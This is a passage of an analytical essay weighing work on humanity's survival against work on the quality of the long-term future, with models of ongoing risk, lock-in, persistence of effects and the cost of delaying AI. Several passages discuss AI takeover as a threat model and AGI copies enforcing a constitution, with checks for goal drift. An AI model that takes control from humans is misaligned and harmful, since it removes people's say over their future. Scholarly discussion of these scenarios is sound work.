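They also guess that quality is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or build bunkers without persuading anyone else, but rules for space or for the rights of digital minds need legislation and probably treaties. Some people will oppose such rules because they stand to lose from them. Many of the decisions are also some way off, so early work may prove irrelevant. In Forethought's introduction to the same series, MacAskill calls doubts about tractability the strongest argument against his view.

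MacAskill and Trammell still find it unlikely that work on quality is hopeless. Suppose that each doubling of effort solves 10 percent of a typical problem. Solving 10 percent of a problem ten times less tractable would then take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original effort, while a problem ten times more tractable would be solved completely after one doubling. Most problems that people can make any headway on should therefore fall within this range. They find recent history more persuasive than this argument. A decade earlier, they had been very sceptical that anyone could do much about the risk of AI taking over, and dozens of organisations now work on it.

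If neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out, the comparison depends on scale. Taken literally, their estimates imply that extra work on quality does between 10 and 1,000 times as much good as extra work on survival. They conclude only that the two are at least roughly comparable in value, which is sensible because tractability is their least certain estimate.

#### Could the quality of the future be settled already?

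Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) considers the chance that a surviving civilisation achieves a mostly-great future, one at least half as good as the best. It distinguishes between being uncertain because the outcome is still open and being uncertain because the outcome depends on something we don't know. Similarly, a campaigner may give a city bill even odds of passing because the councillors are undecided, or because they will all follow a mayor whose opinion is unknown. Lobbying the councillors works better if they are undecided.

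The essay's model assumes that a unit of effort changes the logarithm of the odds of success by a fixed amount. If the true chance of success is p, the effort then raises it in proportion to p × (1 − p), which is largest at even odds and close to zero when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. For someone unsure of the true chance, the expected effect is proportional to

p̄ × (1 − p̄) − variance,

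where p̄ is their average estimate and the variance measures how far the possible values of p are spread around it.

If someone is sure that the chance of a mostly-great future is 10 percent, the effect of effort is proportional to 0.09. If they instead think there is a 90 percent probability that the chance is 1 percent and a 10 percent probability that it is 91 percent, their average estimate is still 10 percent, but the expected effect is proportional to about 0.017, less than a fifth as much.

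The essay's estimates of the uncertainty reduce the expected effect of work on quality by about 60 percent. The same correction applies to survival, but it is probably smaller because people know more about what threatens survival. Overall, according to Forethought's summary, work on quality looks about half as promising as before. This change is small compared with the differences between existing estimates, which vary by factors of hundreds. The model is also a poor guide to small permanent losses, because it measures only whether civilisation passes a threshold, and making every surviving future one percent worse would rarely move a future across that threshold.

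### When survival and quality are not independent

The product P × K can mislead when the same conditions affect both factors. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run:

| | Risk of catastrophe | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Well run | 2% | 19% |
| Badly run | 38% | 1% |

Across both cases the average risk is 20 percent and the average quality is 10 percent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the probability that the world is badly run is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02), or 95 percent. The rescued future is worth only 1.9 percent of the achievable value on average, so raising the chance of survival is about a fifth as valuable as the 10 percent average suggests. The correction is slightly larger if K is averaged only over futures that survive, as the model defines it, because well-run worlds survive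 more often and K rises to about 12 percent.

This depends on how the safety measure works. The calculation applies to a measure that removes the same share of the risk in both worlds, such as a tenth, and so prevents 19 times as many catastrophes in the badly run world. If a measure instead lowers the risk by one percentage point in each world, the futures it saves are worth 10 percent on average and no correction is needed.

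The connection could also run the other way. MacAskill and Trammell suggest that people may underestimate how much a given amount of computing can achieve. If so, AI systems will become dangerous more suddenly, but the best futures will also be more valuable, and preventing an AI takeover will preserve more value than it seems. They think this effect is probably weaker than the one in the example, but admit this is debatable.

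Human extinction might also destroy less value than the model suggests. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that, if humans alone died out, another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation. If they are right, a pandemic that killed every human but spared other animals would destroy only part of the future's expected value. This reduces the value of preventing that kind of extinction, but not the value of preventing a disaster that would also rule out a successor civilisation.

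### If the danger never goes away

Both models assume that the future will be very long if humanity survives the next century or so. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Many people who want to reduce existential risk believe it is very high, perhaps 20 percent this century. Thorstad argues that if the risk stays that high, reducing it now does little good, because humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway.

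His simplest model gives every future century the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, and adding up the value of all the centuries that people might survive gives

V = v × (1 − r) / r.

With a risk of 20 percent a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999. Whatever the level of risk, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century of human life. Even making this century perfectly safe is therefore worth only v.

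If future centuries grow in value, reducing risk is worth more, but the increase is much smaller when the risk is high. Suppose the value of each century grows with the square of the time elapsed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 50,000 times the value of the present century if the risk is 0.2 percent a century, but only 4.5 times if it is 20 percent.

Thorstad suggests that the same reasoning weakens other ways of improving the long-term future, and his formula shows by how much. A permanent loss of one percent costs 0.01 × V, and an increase of d in this century's risk costs d × v / r:

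| Risk per century | Value of the future | Cost of a permanent 1% loss | Cost of one more point of risk this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 0.04v | 0.05v |
| 2% | 49v | 0.49v | 0.5v |
| 0.2% | 499v | 4.99v | 5v |
| 0.02% | 4,999v | 50v | 50v |

Between the bottom row and the top, high continuing risk makes both losses at least a thousand times smaller but barely changes their ratio. A permanent loss f is as bad as an increase in risk of f × (1 − r). This is the same equivalence as before, since 1 − r is the chance of surviving this century, and it also holds if later centuries are more valuable. Thorstad's argument therefore matters a great deal when choosing between the long-term future and people alive today, but much less when choosing between preventing a catastrophe and preventing a partial loss.

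The timing of the loss can still matter. If the loss begins five centuries from now and the risk stays at 20 percent a century, the chance that anybody will be alive when it starts is only one in three. With constant value per century, the expected loss falls to about a third of the figure in the table. In that case, high continuing risk favours preventing a catastrophe now.

Reducing the risk in every century, which MacAskill and Trammell assume nobody can do, could also be better. If the risk is 20 percent a century, a relative reduction of one percent in every century, to 19.8 percent, is worth about 0.05v, slightly more than the 0.04v from making all later centuries one percent better.

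#### Could humanity become permanently safe?

Reducing risk now would be far more valuable if humanity were in a short "time of perils" that would be followed by low risk. In Thorstad's model, if the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 of a century, because people would probably not survive to reach the safer period.

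Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a drop in risk unconvincing. People might become wiser, but nobody has explained how wisdom would produce the enormous drop required. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but in the economic model behind this idea, the danger comes from consumption, when most of it probably comes from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at one in ten thousand, out of a total existential risk of one in six. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will make civilisation safe.

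The main reply is that lasting safety can matter even if it is unlikely. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2025) points out in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Suppose someone assigns a 99 percent probability to a risk of 20 percent in every century and 1 percent to a risk of one in a million. The dangerous possibility adds about four centuries to the expected value of the future, and the safe one adds about 10,000. A permanent one percent loss then removes about 100 centuries of expected value, compared with 0.04 if only the dangerous possibility is counted.

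*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives some reasons to take the possibility of lasting safety seriously. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, threaten people for as long as the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligent AI might be a transition that people either survive or do not. The essay suggests a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

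Uncertainty about the level of risk also makes long survival more likely than the average rate suggests. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this rate was at least ten times too high. Someone who thinks annual risks of 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent are equally likely should give humanity an 18 percent chance of lasting that long, nearly all of it from the lower rate.

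In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad objects that Chappell and others assign substantial probabilities to strong claims without giving much new evidence for them. The objection is fair, since the arithmetic doesn't justify the 1 percent figure. But the future's expected value could still be large even if lasting safety is unlikely. In the example above, the safe possibility contributes more to expected value than the dangerous one unless the probability of the safe one is below about four in a million.

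## Evidence on whether partial losses would be permanent

A loss that people eventually repair does far less harm than a permanent one, so a partial loss is comparable to a percentage point of catastrophe risk only if it lasts roughly as long as civilisation does. Some people who find the ethical arguments convincing still focus on extinction because they doubt that anything else people do today will matter for that long.

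### Why most effects might wash out

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, asked why people who care about the very long run had begun to worry more about dangers that humanity would survive, such as a small group seizing extreme power. She had a strong intuition that the effects of most actions fade, often within years and especially over centuries and millennia. People have often tried to cause lasting change and failed completely. Extinction seemed to her a clear exception, because saving humanity in the next decade would keep making a difference indefinitely.

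Harris's *Summary* outlines a paper in which Thorstad separates effects that do not persist from effects that persist unpredictably. A new law might change who marries whom, and therefore who is alive a thousand years later, without giving any reason to expect those people to be better or worse off. *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (Webb 2021) models this kind of ignorance with a donor who receives signals about how much good each option will do. The signals become noisier the further ahead the donor looks. If the noise grows fast enough, even an effect that lasts forever has only a finite expected value, and a short-term project may do better.

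Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, shows how quickly even a small recurring chance of losing a benefit adds up. If the benefits of a good deed have an even chance of being lost in each century, their chance of lasting a billion years is 1 in 2^10,000,000. Schwitzgebel also tries much more generous assumptions, in which people have a 1 percent chance of locking in good values and nearly eliminating existential risk within 10,000 years, and the benefits then have only a 1 percent chance of ending in each million years. Even if the lock-in succeeds, the benefits have a 0.004 percent chance of lasting another billion years.

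The arithmetic is right, but it concerns only what is left after a billion years. At a loss rate of 1 percent per million years, the benefits would last 100 million years on average, which is long enough to matter a great deal. The bleaker calculation also assumes that the loss rate is known. As with extinction risk, uncertainty about the rate makes long survival more likely. If there is even a 1 percent chance that the rate is one in ten billion per year, the benefits have about a 0.9 percent chance of lasting a billion years.

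### Tarsney's epistemic challenge

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) models attempts to put the world into a better state in the hope that it will stay there. The value of such an attempt depends on how much better the state is, how much people can raise the chance of reaching it, and how long it lasts. It also depends, as with Ord's example of farming, on how long the worse state would have lasted otherwise. Vasco Grilo, in a reply to Hutchinson, gives the example of the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens. If the ban lasts forever but would have come 3 to 10 years later without the campaign for it, the campaigners achieved only 3 to 10 years of benefit.

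Tarsney assumes that each year brings a small chance r of an event that cancels the difference people made. If the aim is human survival, a later catastrophe would cancel it, and so would the arrival of another civilisation that would have taken humanity's place. The chance that no such event happens within t years is e^(−rt), so the expected value of the attempt is

p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the increase in the chance of reaching the better state and v(t) is how much better that state is in year t. The cancelling events work like a discount rate, although nobody is treating later people as less important.

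If people stay in the solar system and v is constant, the integral is about v/r, so making cancellation ten times less likely makes the attempt ten times as valuable. If they spread through space at a steady speed, v grows roughly with the cube of time, and the same change can make the attempt ten thousand times as valuable.

Tarsney's worked case compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. To estimate by how much, he supposes that all of humanity could raise that chance by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, and that $1 million buys a proportional share of that labour. This gives p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which he considers far too pessimistic. The table shows the value of the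 research as a multiple of the value of the public health programmes:

| Chance of cancellation each year | People stay in the solar system | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 4.4 trillion |

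The research is the better choice if the yearly chance of cancellation is below about 1 in 7,400 for a civilisation that spreads through space, or 1 in 83 million for one that does not. The second threshold depends heavily on the pessimistic inputs, which make it look almost impossible to meet. It would rise to about 1 in 170 if $1 million could raise the chance of survival by one in ten billion and the solar system eventually held a hundred times as much value as Earth does today.

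Uncertainty about the cancellation rate r helps the long-term option because the possible gains are so large. Suppose someone gives a one in a thousand chance to settling other stars, and then a one in a thousand chance to r being as low as one in a million per year. The research still does at least 47 times as much expected good as the health programmes. Tarsney concludes that the case for the long term survives his challenge if people simply maximise expected value. But on some plausible views the case depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits, and he thinks it is reasonable to hesitate to rely on those. He also sees some reason to plan for thousands or millions of years instead of billions.

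Defenders of Maxipok can draw a good argument from Tarsney's model. He suggests that later generations can undo a change in values or institutions fairly easily, or make the same change themselves if nobody makes it now, so r, the yearly chance of cancellation, is probably higher for such changes than for survival. Suppose a bad institution makes the future one percent worse, and r is 1 in 1,000 for the institution and 1 in 100,000 for survival. If people stay in the solar system, a one percentage point rise in extinction risk is then about 100 times as bad as the institution. If they settle other stars, it is nearly 100 million times as bad, based on the figures in the table.

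Even a small chance of lock-in removes most of this gap. If the institution has a 1 percent chance of lasting as long as humanity does, its expected harm is at least 1 percent of what it would be if it were certain to last that long. The rise in extinction risk is then at most about 100 times as bad as the institution, whether or not people settle other stars. So the comparison depends much more on how likely an institution is to become extremely durable than on how long institutions usually last.

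### What history can show

Forecasters have a poor record even over short periods. Tarsney notes that political and economic experts sometimes do little better than chance, that their accuracy falls as they look further ahead, and that no substantial collection of forecasts covers more than a century. He can think of few people who correctly foresaw the effects of their choices centuries later, though the founders of some family fortunes may be an exception.

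People who tried to make a society's beliefs permanent by force have had mixed results. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill notes that Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later. In contrast, the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. It may be easier to destroy a way of life permanently than to establish one permanently. If so, partial losses could last longer than deliberate improvements.

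Economists have also measured how long the effects of past events last, usually by comparing places with different histories. From 1573 to 1812, Spain imposed a system of forced mining labour on part of the Andes. Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) found that households in the affected districts still consumed about 25 percent less than those just outside. *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, found that German towns whose inhabitants attacked Jews during the Black Death were more likely to see violence against Jews in the 1920s, nearly 600 years later. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

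The main statistical criticism of this research is that neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons, so a hundred towns provide much less evidence than a hundred independent cases. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly re-examined more than two dozen such studies, replacing the historical event with random patterns that varied smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, the random patterns often explained the modern data better than the real history did. This suggests that the literature overstates how common long persistence is, though it does not refute every finding, and comparisons across a sharp border are less vulnerable to the problem.

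Even perfect studies of this kind would provide little evidence about whether an effect will last a billion years. An effect has a 55 percent chance of lasting 600 years if its yearly chance of cancellation is 1 in 1,000, and a 99 percent chance if it is 1 in 100,000. Observing that an effect has lasted 600 years therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of less than two, although the average lifetimes at these rates are 1,000 and 100,000 years. Historical evidence can show that some effects last more than a few generations, but it can hardly distinguish a long-lived effect from a permanent one.

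### Why this century might be different

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. Societies have kept changing partly because leaders die, their successors have different values, and rivals or new inventions disrupt their plans. If technology removes these causes of change, the long record of failed attempts at permanence may be a poor guide to whether future attempts would fail.

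MacAskill also thinks a ruler could secure lasting power in stages. A government that can stay in power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If every stage is twice as long as the last and has a 90 percent chance of success, the government needs 27 stages to last a billion years and has about a 6 percent chance of completing them all. If the chance of failure also halves at every stage, starting from 10 percent, it has about an 81 percent chance. If the chance of failure stays at 10 percent every decade, it has essentially no chance. Schwitzgebel's argument from compounding risk is therefore decisive only if power does not become easier to keep.

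Hutchinson points out that new technology has often upset balances of power, and that advanced AI would bring unusually rapid invention. MacAskill answers that inventions must eventually run out, or at least slow down, as people discover most of what is possible. But this slowdown would stabilize only a regime that had already survived the upheaval.

#### Institutions that AI systems enforce

The most detailed case concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any values and to build institutions that pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

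Forethought's essay explains how a dominant world power could use AGI to keep a constitution in force. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It would then put the AGI in charge, or build police and military robots that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that do not. Keeping copies of the AGI in many places would protect it from accidents. As the working systems learned and changed, the government could reload the original AGI to check whether their goals had shifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's systems were designed to do.

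One difficulty is that concepts and beliefs keep changing. A constitution that protects "persons" will eventually have to cover beings its drafters never imagined. If the original AGI cannot learn, it may misjudge these cases, but if it can learn, its understanding of the rule may gradually change. Schwitzgebel adds that a very rigid system might fail to respond to unforeseen dangers, which would increase existential risk. He also doubts we could bind creative and intelligent descendants to our values forever.

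These are good reasons to doubt that any constitution will keep exactly its original meaning, but a partial loss can be permanent even if that meaning changes. Finnveden and his co-authors count a feature of society as locked in once far fewer outcomes are likely than before, even if society keeps changing. For example, a regime could reinterpret its laws every century and still never restore a freedom it had abolished.

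Chance failures could also break the regime. Copying protects well against failures that occur independently. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, and a healthy majority repairs the rest, the chance that most copies fail in the same year is about one in 100,000 with five copies and about three in 10¹⁷ with 21. But identical copies share the same flaws, so a situation that confuses one may confuse all of them. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, the regime would have to keep the yearly chance of such a shared failure below about one in 1.4 billion. No human institution or machine has a record that could show this is achievable.

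#### The end of leaders' natural deaths

Death has ended many dictatorships, but it may soon stop doing so, because a ruler could use medicine that prevents ageing or live on as a digital copy. MacAskill imagines Stalin training a close imitation of himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely.

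Even a ruler who died could control what came next by designing successors. Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views, and moral progress may work the same way. If parents or governments can choose the preferences of the next generation, they may remove this source of change even in a free society. People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could make their faith immune to evidence, perhaps under pressure from other believers to prove their loyalty.

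However, a ruler's views could change over a very long life. Someone who ruled for a million years could become curious, bored or reckless, and if nobody could resist them, a single change of mind could transform the world. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might give up power or reflect on their values, but thinks someone who can avoid opposing arguments is less likely to reflect seriously. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement about the psychology of people unlike any who have lived.

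#### The first division of space

The first division of space could last even if no single group ruled everyone. If a group can defend a star system against a much stronger attacker, whoever claims it first can keep it. Forethought gives several reasons to expect such strong defense: star systems are extremely far apart, targets light years away would be hard to hit, and defenders could surround themselves with protective dust or threaten to destroy what the attackers wanted.

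Early settlers might claim whatever they reached, or governments might auction star systems to the richest bidders. Later trade could change the distribution of ownership, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. In a reply to Hutchinson, OscarD argues that the values behind the earliest missions to other galaxies could therefore become permanent. This might happen soon after advanced AI arrives. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond.

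Hutchinson replied that people would probably launch early probes and then overtake them with better ones. How much later a faster probe can leave and still arrive first depends on the distance and the probes' speeds. If the first probes travel at half the speed of light and later ones at nine tenths, the later ones can leave up to about 9 years later for a star 10 light years away. For the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, they can leave up to about 2.2 million years later. If the first probes already travel at 99 percent of the speed of light, nothing that leaves more than about 25,000 years later can beat them to Andromeda, and for the nearby star the limit is about five weeks.

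The objection is therefore strong for distant galaxies, which contain most of the resources, and weak for nearby stars. But overtaking only changes who arrives first. If the first arrivals can hold what they reach, the division still becomes permanent, though later and perhaps in favour of different people. The larger uncertainty is whether defenders would have the advantage. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways around them, and nobody has experience of interstellar war.

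### Whether survival is really an exception

Ben Millwood, another participant in the discussion of Hutchinson's essay, questions whether preventing extinction is more permanent than other changes. Like Thorstad, he notes that saving humanity now matters enormously only if extinction risk eventually falls to a very low level and stays there. People who expect this often point to space settlement as the reason. But he argues that whatever makes survival permanent may make other things permanent too, and that settling space might give people's ideas and social structures "the same shot at immortality it does us".

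The argument works best for features that distance protects. If distance keeps a plague from spreading between star systems, it may also keep reformers from reaching a tyranny. But a uniform world order might break apart as its settlers moved beyond its control. If humanity's safety instead depended on a powerful government watching for dangerous weapons everywhere, that government would have to last, and its faults could last with it. Millwood accepts that someone could reasonably expect only survival to become permanent, but they would need to explain what would protect people without also protecting some of their institutions.

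Hutchinson partly agreed. She thought she might have rounded the chance of locking in values down to zero and the chance of locking in survival up to certainty. She also doubted that her intuitions about lasting change would be reliable once superintelligent AI arrived, and was inclined to give somewhat more priority to dangers other than extinction. She remained unsure, partly because she worried that she was following a change of mood among her colleagues.

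The loss from human extinction may also not be permanent. MacAskill thinks another species would probably rebuild civilisation if humans alone died out. In Forethought's essay, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if no other species rebuilt civilisation. On those estimates, the chance that human extinction would leave the region empty is at most about a quarter. If the replacements would be as good as our descendants, preventing human extinction is worth about 75 percent less than if nobody would replace us.

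People who think only extinction has lasting effects also have to give up a common reason for working on AI safety. AI systems that took control, or even killed everyone, would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. Forethought points out that someone sceptical about all other lasting effects can justify preventing the end of civilisation, but not an AI takeover that leaves a different civilisation in charge. Anyone who expects such a takeover to make the distant future worse already believes that an event other than extinction can have lasting and predictable effects. They may still think the difference between human and AI rule will last longer than any difference between human governments, but that is a claim about degree.

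### When a disaster becomes a permanent loss

The same questions apply to wars, pandemics and other disasters that kill many people without ending civilisation. Hutchinson thinks humanity could recover even from shocks that killed the vast majority of people. A full recovery would make the disaster a temporary setback, so a large permanent loss would occur only if humanity's long-term future after recovering were worse than it would have been without the disaster.

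This could happen if the disaster destroyed something that survivors could not recreate, such as a culture with unusually good values, or if it changed who held power shortly before a lock-in. Suppose a nuclear war has a 10 percent chance of leaving authoritarian states in charge when people divide up space, and that this would make the future 5 percent worse. The expected loss is 0.5 percent of the surviving future. If the chance of survival is 80 percent, that is as bad as adding 0.4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, not counting the chance that the war leads to extinction. The same war a million years before any lock-in would probably matter far less, because the societies that eventually made the lasting decisions would have had time to change many times.

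Arepo, a participant who has written separately about lesser catastrophes, replies to Hutchinson that nobody can estimate their long-term harm precisely, but that this is no reason to assume it is negligible compared with extinction. That is correct, but people also need some reason to expect the lasting effects to be bad. Schwitzgebel gives a deliberately uncomfortable example in which a nuclear war has a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity, but otherwise frightens the survivors into reducing existential risk from 2 percent to 1.9 percent a century for the next 10,000 years. The war would raise humanity's chance of surviving that long from 13.3 to 14.0 percent.

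Schwitzgebel invented the numbers to show how easily people can tell a story in which a disaster helps the distant future, not to recommend starting a war. The story depends on survivors remembering the lesson for 10,000 years, which is at least as doubtful as the lasting damage that others fear. A war would also kill enormous numbers of people now, whatever its later effects. But a disaster can break up bad arrangements as well as good ones, so the permanent loss depends on what it interrupts and who rebuilds afterwards.

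## Estimates of what it costs to delay a powerful technology

Some of what people lose by delaying a powerful technology is certainly lost for good. Nobody can recover the light that a star has already sent into empty space, or reach a galaxy that has moved too far away. If a technology such as advanced AI would let people settle space, each year without it permanently removes a tiny share of the achievable future. But waiting also changes other things that matter much more.

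### Potential lives lost per second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated the loss by counting the minds that computers powered by stars could run. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster has 10¹³ stars, that a planet-sized computer could use the energy of one star to perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then run

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

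minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs 10³⁸ potential lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second costs about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

He also gave a more cautious estimate that involves no simulated minds. If ten billion people can live around an average star, the supercluster has room for 10²³ people, and each second of delay means more than 10¹³ fewer lives. He set aside a much higher estimate by Milan Ćirković, 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century, because it assumed that people could use all the energy going to waste in the universe, which no known technology comes close to doing.

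Bostrom's two figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁶, but the proportional loss is the same in both. If the stars shine for another ten billion years, a one-second delay loses about one part in 3 × 10¹⁷ of that time, however many people each star can support.

Bostrom claims that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth more than ten million years of delay. This assumes that each year of delay loses at most about one billionth of the achievable future's value, because one percent divided by ten million is one billionth.

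Paul Christiano (2013), in a blog post also titled *Astronomical waste*, put the loss from delay at no more than about one part in ten billion per year. The universe has existed for roughly ten billion years, so he did not expect its slow processes to destroy value much faster than that. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on astronomical waste explains this reasoning and adds that the universe's expansion and the burning of its fuel seem slow enough to fit the estimate. At that rate, a decade of delay would lose a billionth of the achievable value, and losing one percent would take 100 million years. The age of the universe is only a rough guide, though, because some resources could start to disappear faster late in its history.

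### Galaxies moving out of reach

Ord calculated one part of the loss directly. A signal sent today can reach at most 16.5 billion light years away, and this limit shrinks by about one light year every year as space expands. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks each year by about three parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in five billion. He estimates that about 17.5 billion galaxies are within reach, and about three of them become unreachable every year.

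An earlier calculation by Gott, Jurić and colleagues, in *A Map of the Universe*, used older measurements and put the limit at 4,740 megaparsecs, or about 15.5 billion light years. That reduces the reachable volume by nearly a fifth but leaves the yearly loss at about one part in five billion. Christiano's rough limit was therefore too low by a factor of about two, which makes little difference to the conclusion:

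| Delay | Loss at one part in 10 billion a year | Share of reachable galaxies lost, according to Ord |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.0000001% | 0.0000002% |
| 1 million years | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 50 million years | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100 million years | 1% | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 10% | 20% |

If value is proportional to the number of galaxies people reach, a permanent one percent loss is as bad as waiting about 50 million years. If the chance of survival is 80 percent, a one percentage point rise in existential risk removes 1.25 percent of the expected future and is as bad as waiting about 60 million years. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) concluded that humanity has no need for "a desperate rush" towards intergalactic travel.

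A short delay is worthwhile if it improves the eventual journey even slightly. A spacecraft travelling at half the speed of light can reach half as far as light can, and so an eighth of the volume. Raising its speed from 50 to 51 percent of light speed would add about 6 percent to that volume, enough to justify a delay of roughly 300 million years. Ord also argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the civilisation in each galaxy better by one part in five billion.

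Besides the losses from expansion, delay wastes starlight, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anybody uses the light. The starlight that escapes before a future civilisation arrives will be a negligible part of its energy supply if it can get energy by dropping matter into black holes. Ord points out that stars will turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into starlight. Dropping matter into a black hole can turn 5.7 percent of it into light, more than fifty times as much.

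Some energy might become more useful with time. Erasing a bit of information takes energy in proportion to the temperature, and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years, the background temperature will be about a trillionth of what it is now, so the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation. Ord warns that there may be no hardware that works at such temperatures, and other researchers dispute the strategy of waiting. It is also only a reason to delay using the energy, since people would still have to reach the galaxies before they moved too far away.

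All these figures depend on the standard model of dark energy, in which the universe's expansion accelerates. If the acceleration ended, light could eventually reach any galaxy, and delay would put none permanently out of reach. If dark energy instead grew denser, the expansion could eventually tear galaxies apart, giving people an earlier deadline. Ord noted in 2021 that measurements were consistent with the standard model but that some evidence cast doubt on it.

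### What else changes while people wait

Suppose humanity faces a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe each year until a technology arrives that would remove that risk. A ten-year delay would then reduce the expected future by about one percent, which is five million times the loss from galaxies lost in that decade. The Forum's topic page uses a much lower risk, 0.1 percent for the whole decade, and the expected loss is still a million times Christiano's figure.

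Delaying a technology adds to a danger only if the technology would have reduced it. AI might help people stop pandemics or avoid wars, so a delay could leave them exposed to both for longer. But if the danger comes from the technology itself, people will face it whenever they deploy the technology, and waiting may give them time to make it safer.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these two kinds of risk against each other. Call the yearly background risk h, and suppose that deploying AGI ends it. Let p be the chance that deployment itself causes a catastrophe, and suppose that safety research reduces p by a proportion r each year. Waiting one more year costs about h × (1 − p) and gains about r × p. The two are equal when

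p = h / (h + r).

People should wait until the risk of deployment falls to that level and then go ahead. The table assumes that the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year:

| Yearly loss from waiting | Risk at which to deploy | Time to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% background risk | 8.7% | 17 years |
| 0.1% background risk | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 0.01% background risk | 0.09% | 59 years |
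| Lost galaxies only | 2 in a billion | 184 years |

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In this calculation, such a gamble is rational only if the background risk is high or safety research is slow. For example, at a background risk of 0.1 percent and safety progress of 2 percent a year, people should deploy at a risk of nearly 5 percent. The longer waits in the table are less reliable because nobody knows whether researchers could keep reducing the risk at the same rate for many decades.

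The background risk could also change during a delay. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that people may now be rich enough to build weapons that could destroy them but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. If so, slower growth could prolong the most dangerous period.

Waiting may also change who builds the technology and how they use it. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists many ways a pause in AI development could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. If a pause exempted national security, armed forces might take over development, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Governments might build a surveillance system to enforce the pause and keep the system afterward. Computer chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance explosively once it ended.

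Suppose a ten-year pause has a 10 percent chance of putting a worse group in charge, which would make the surviving future 5 percent worse. The expected loss is 0.5 percent of the surviving future, about 2.5 million times the loss from receding galaxies. If the chance of survival is 80 percent, the pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points to compensate. A pause could just as well put a better group in charge or give governments time to agree on good rules. On an impersonal view, the loss from waiting therefore depends almost entirely on how waiting affects survival and the quality of the future.

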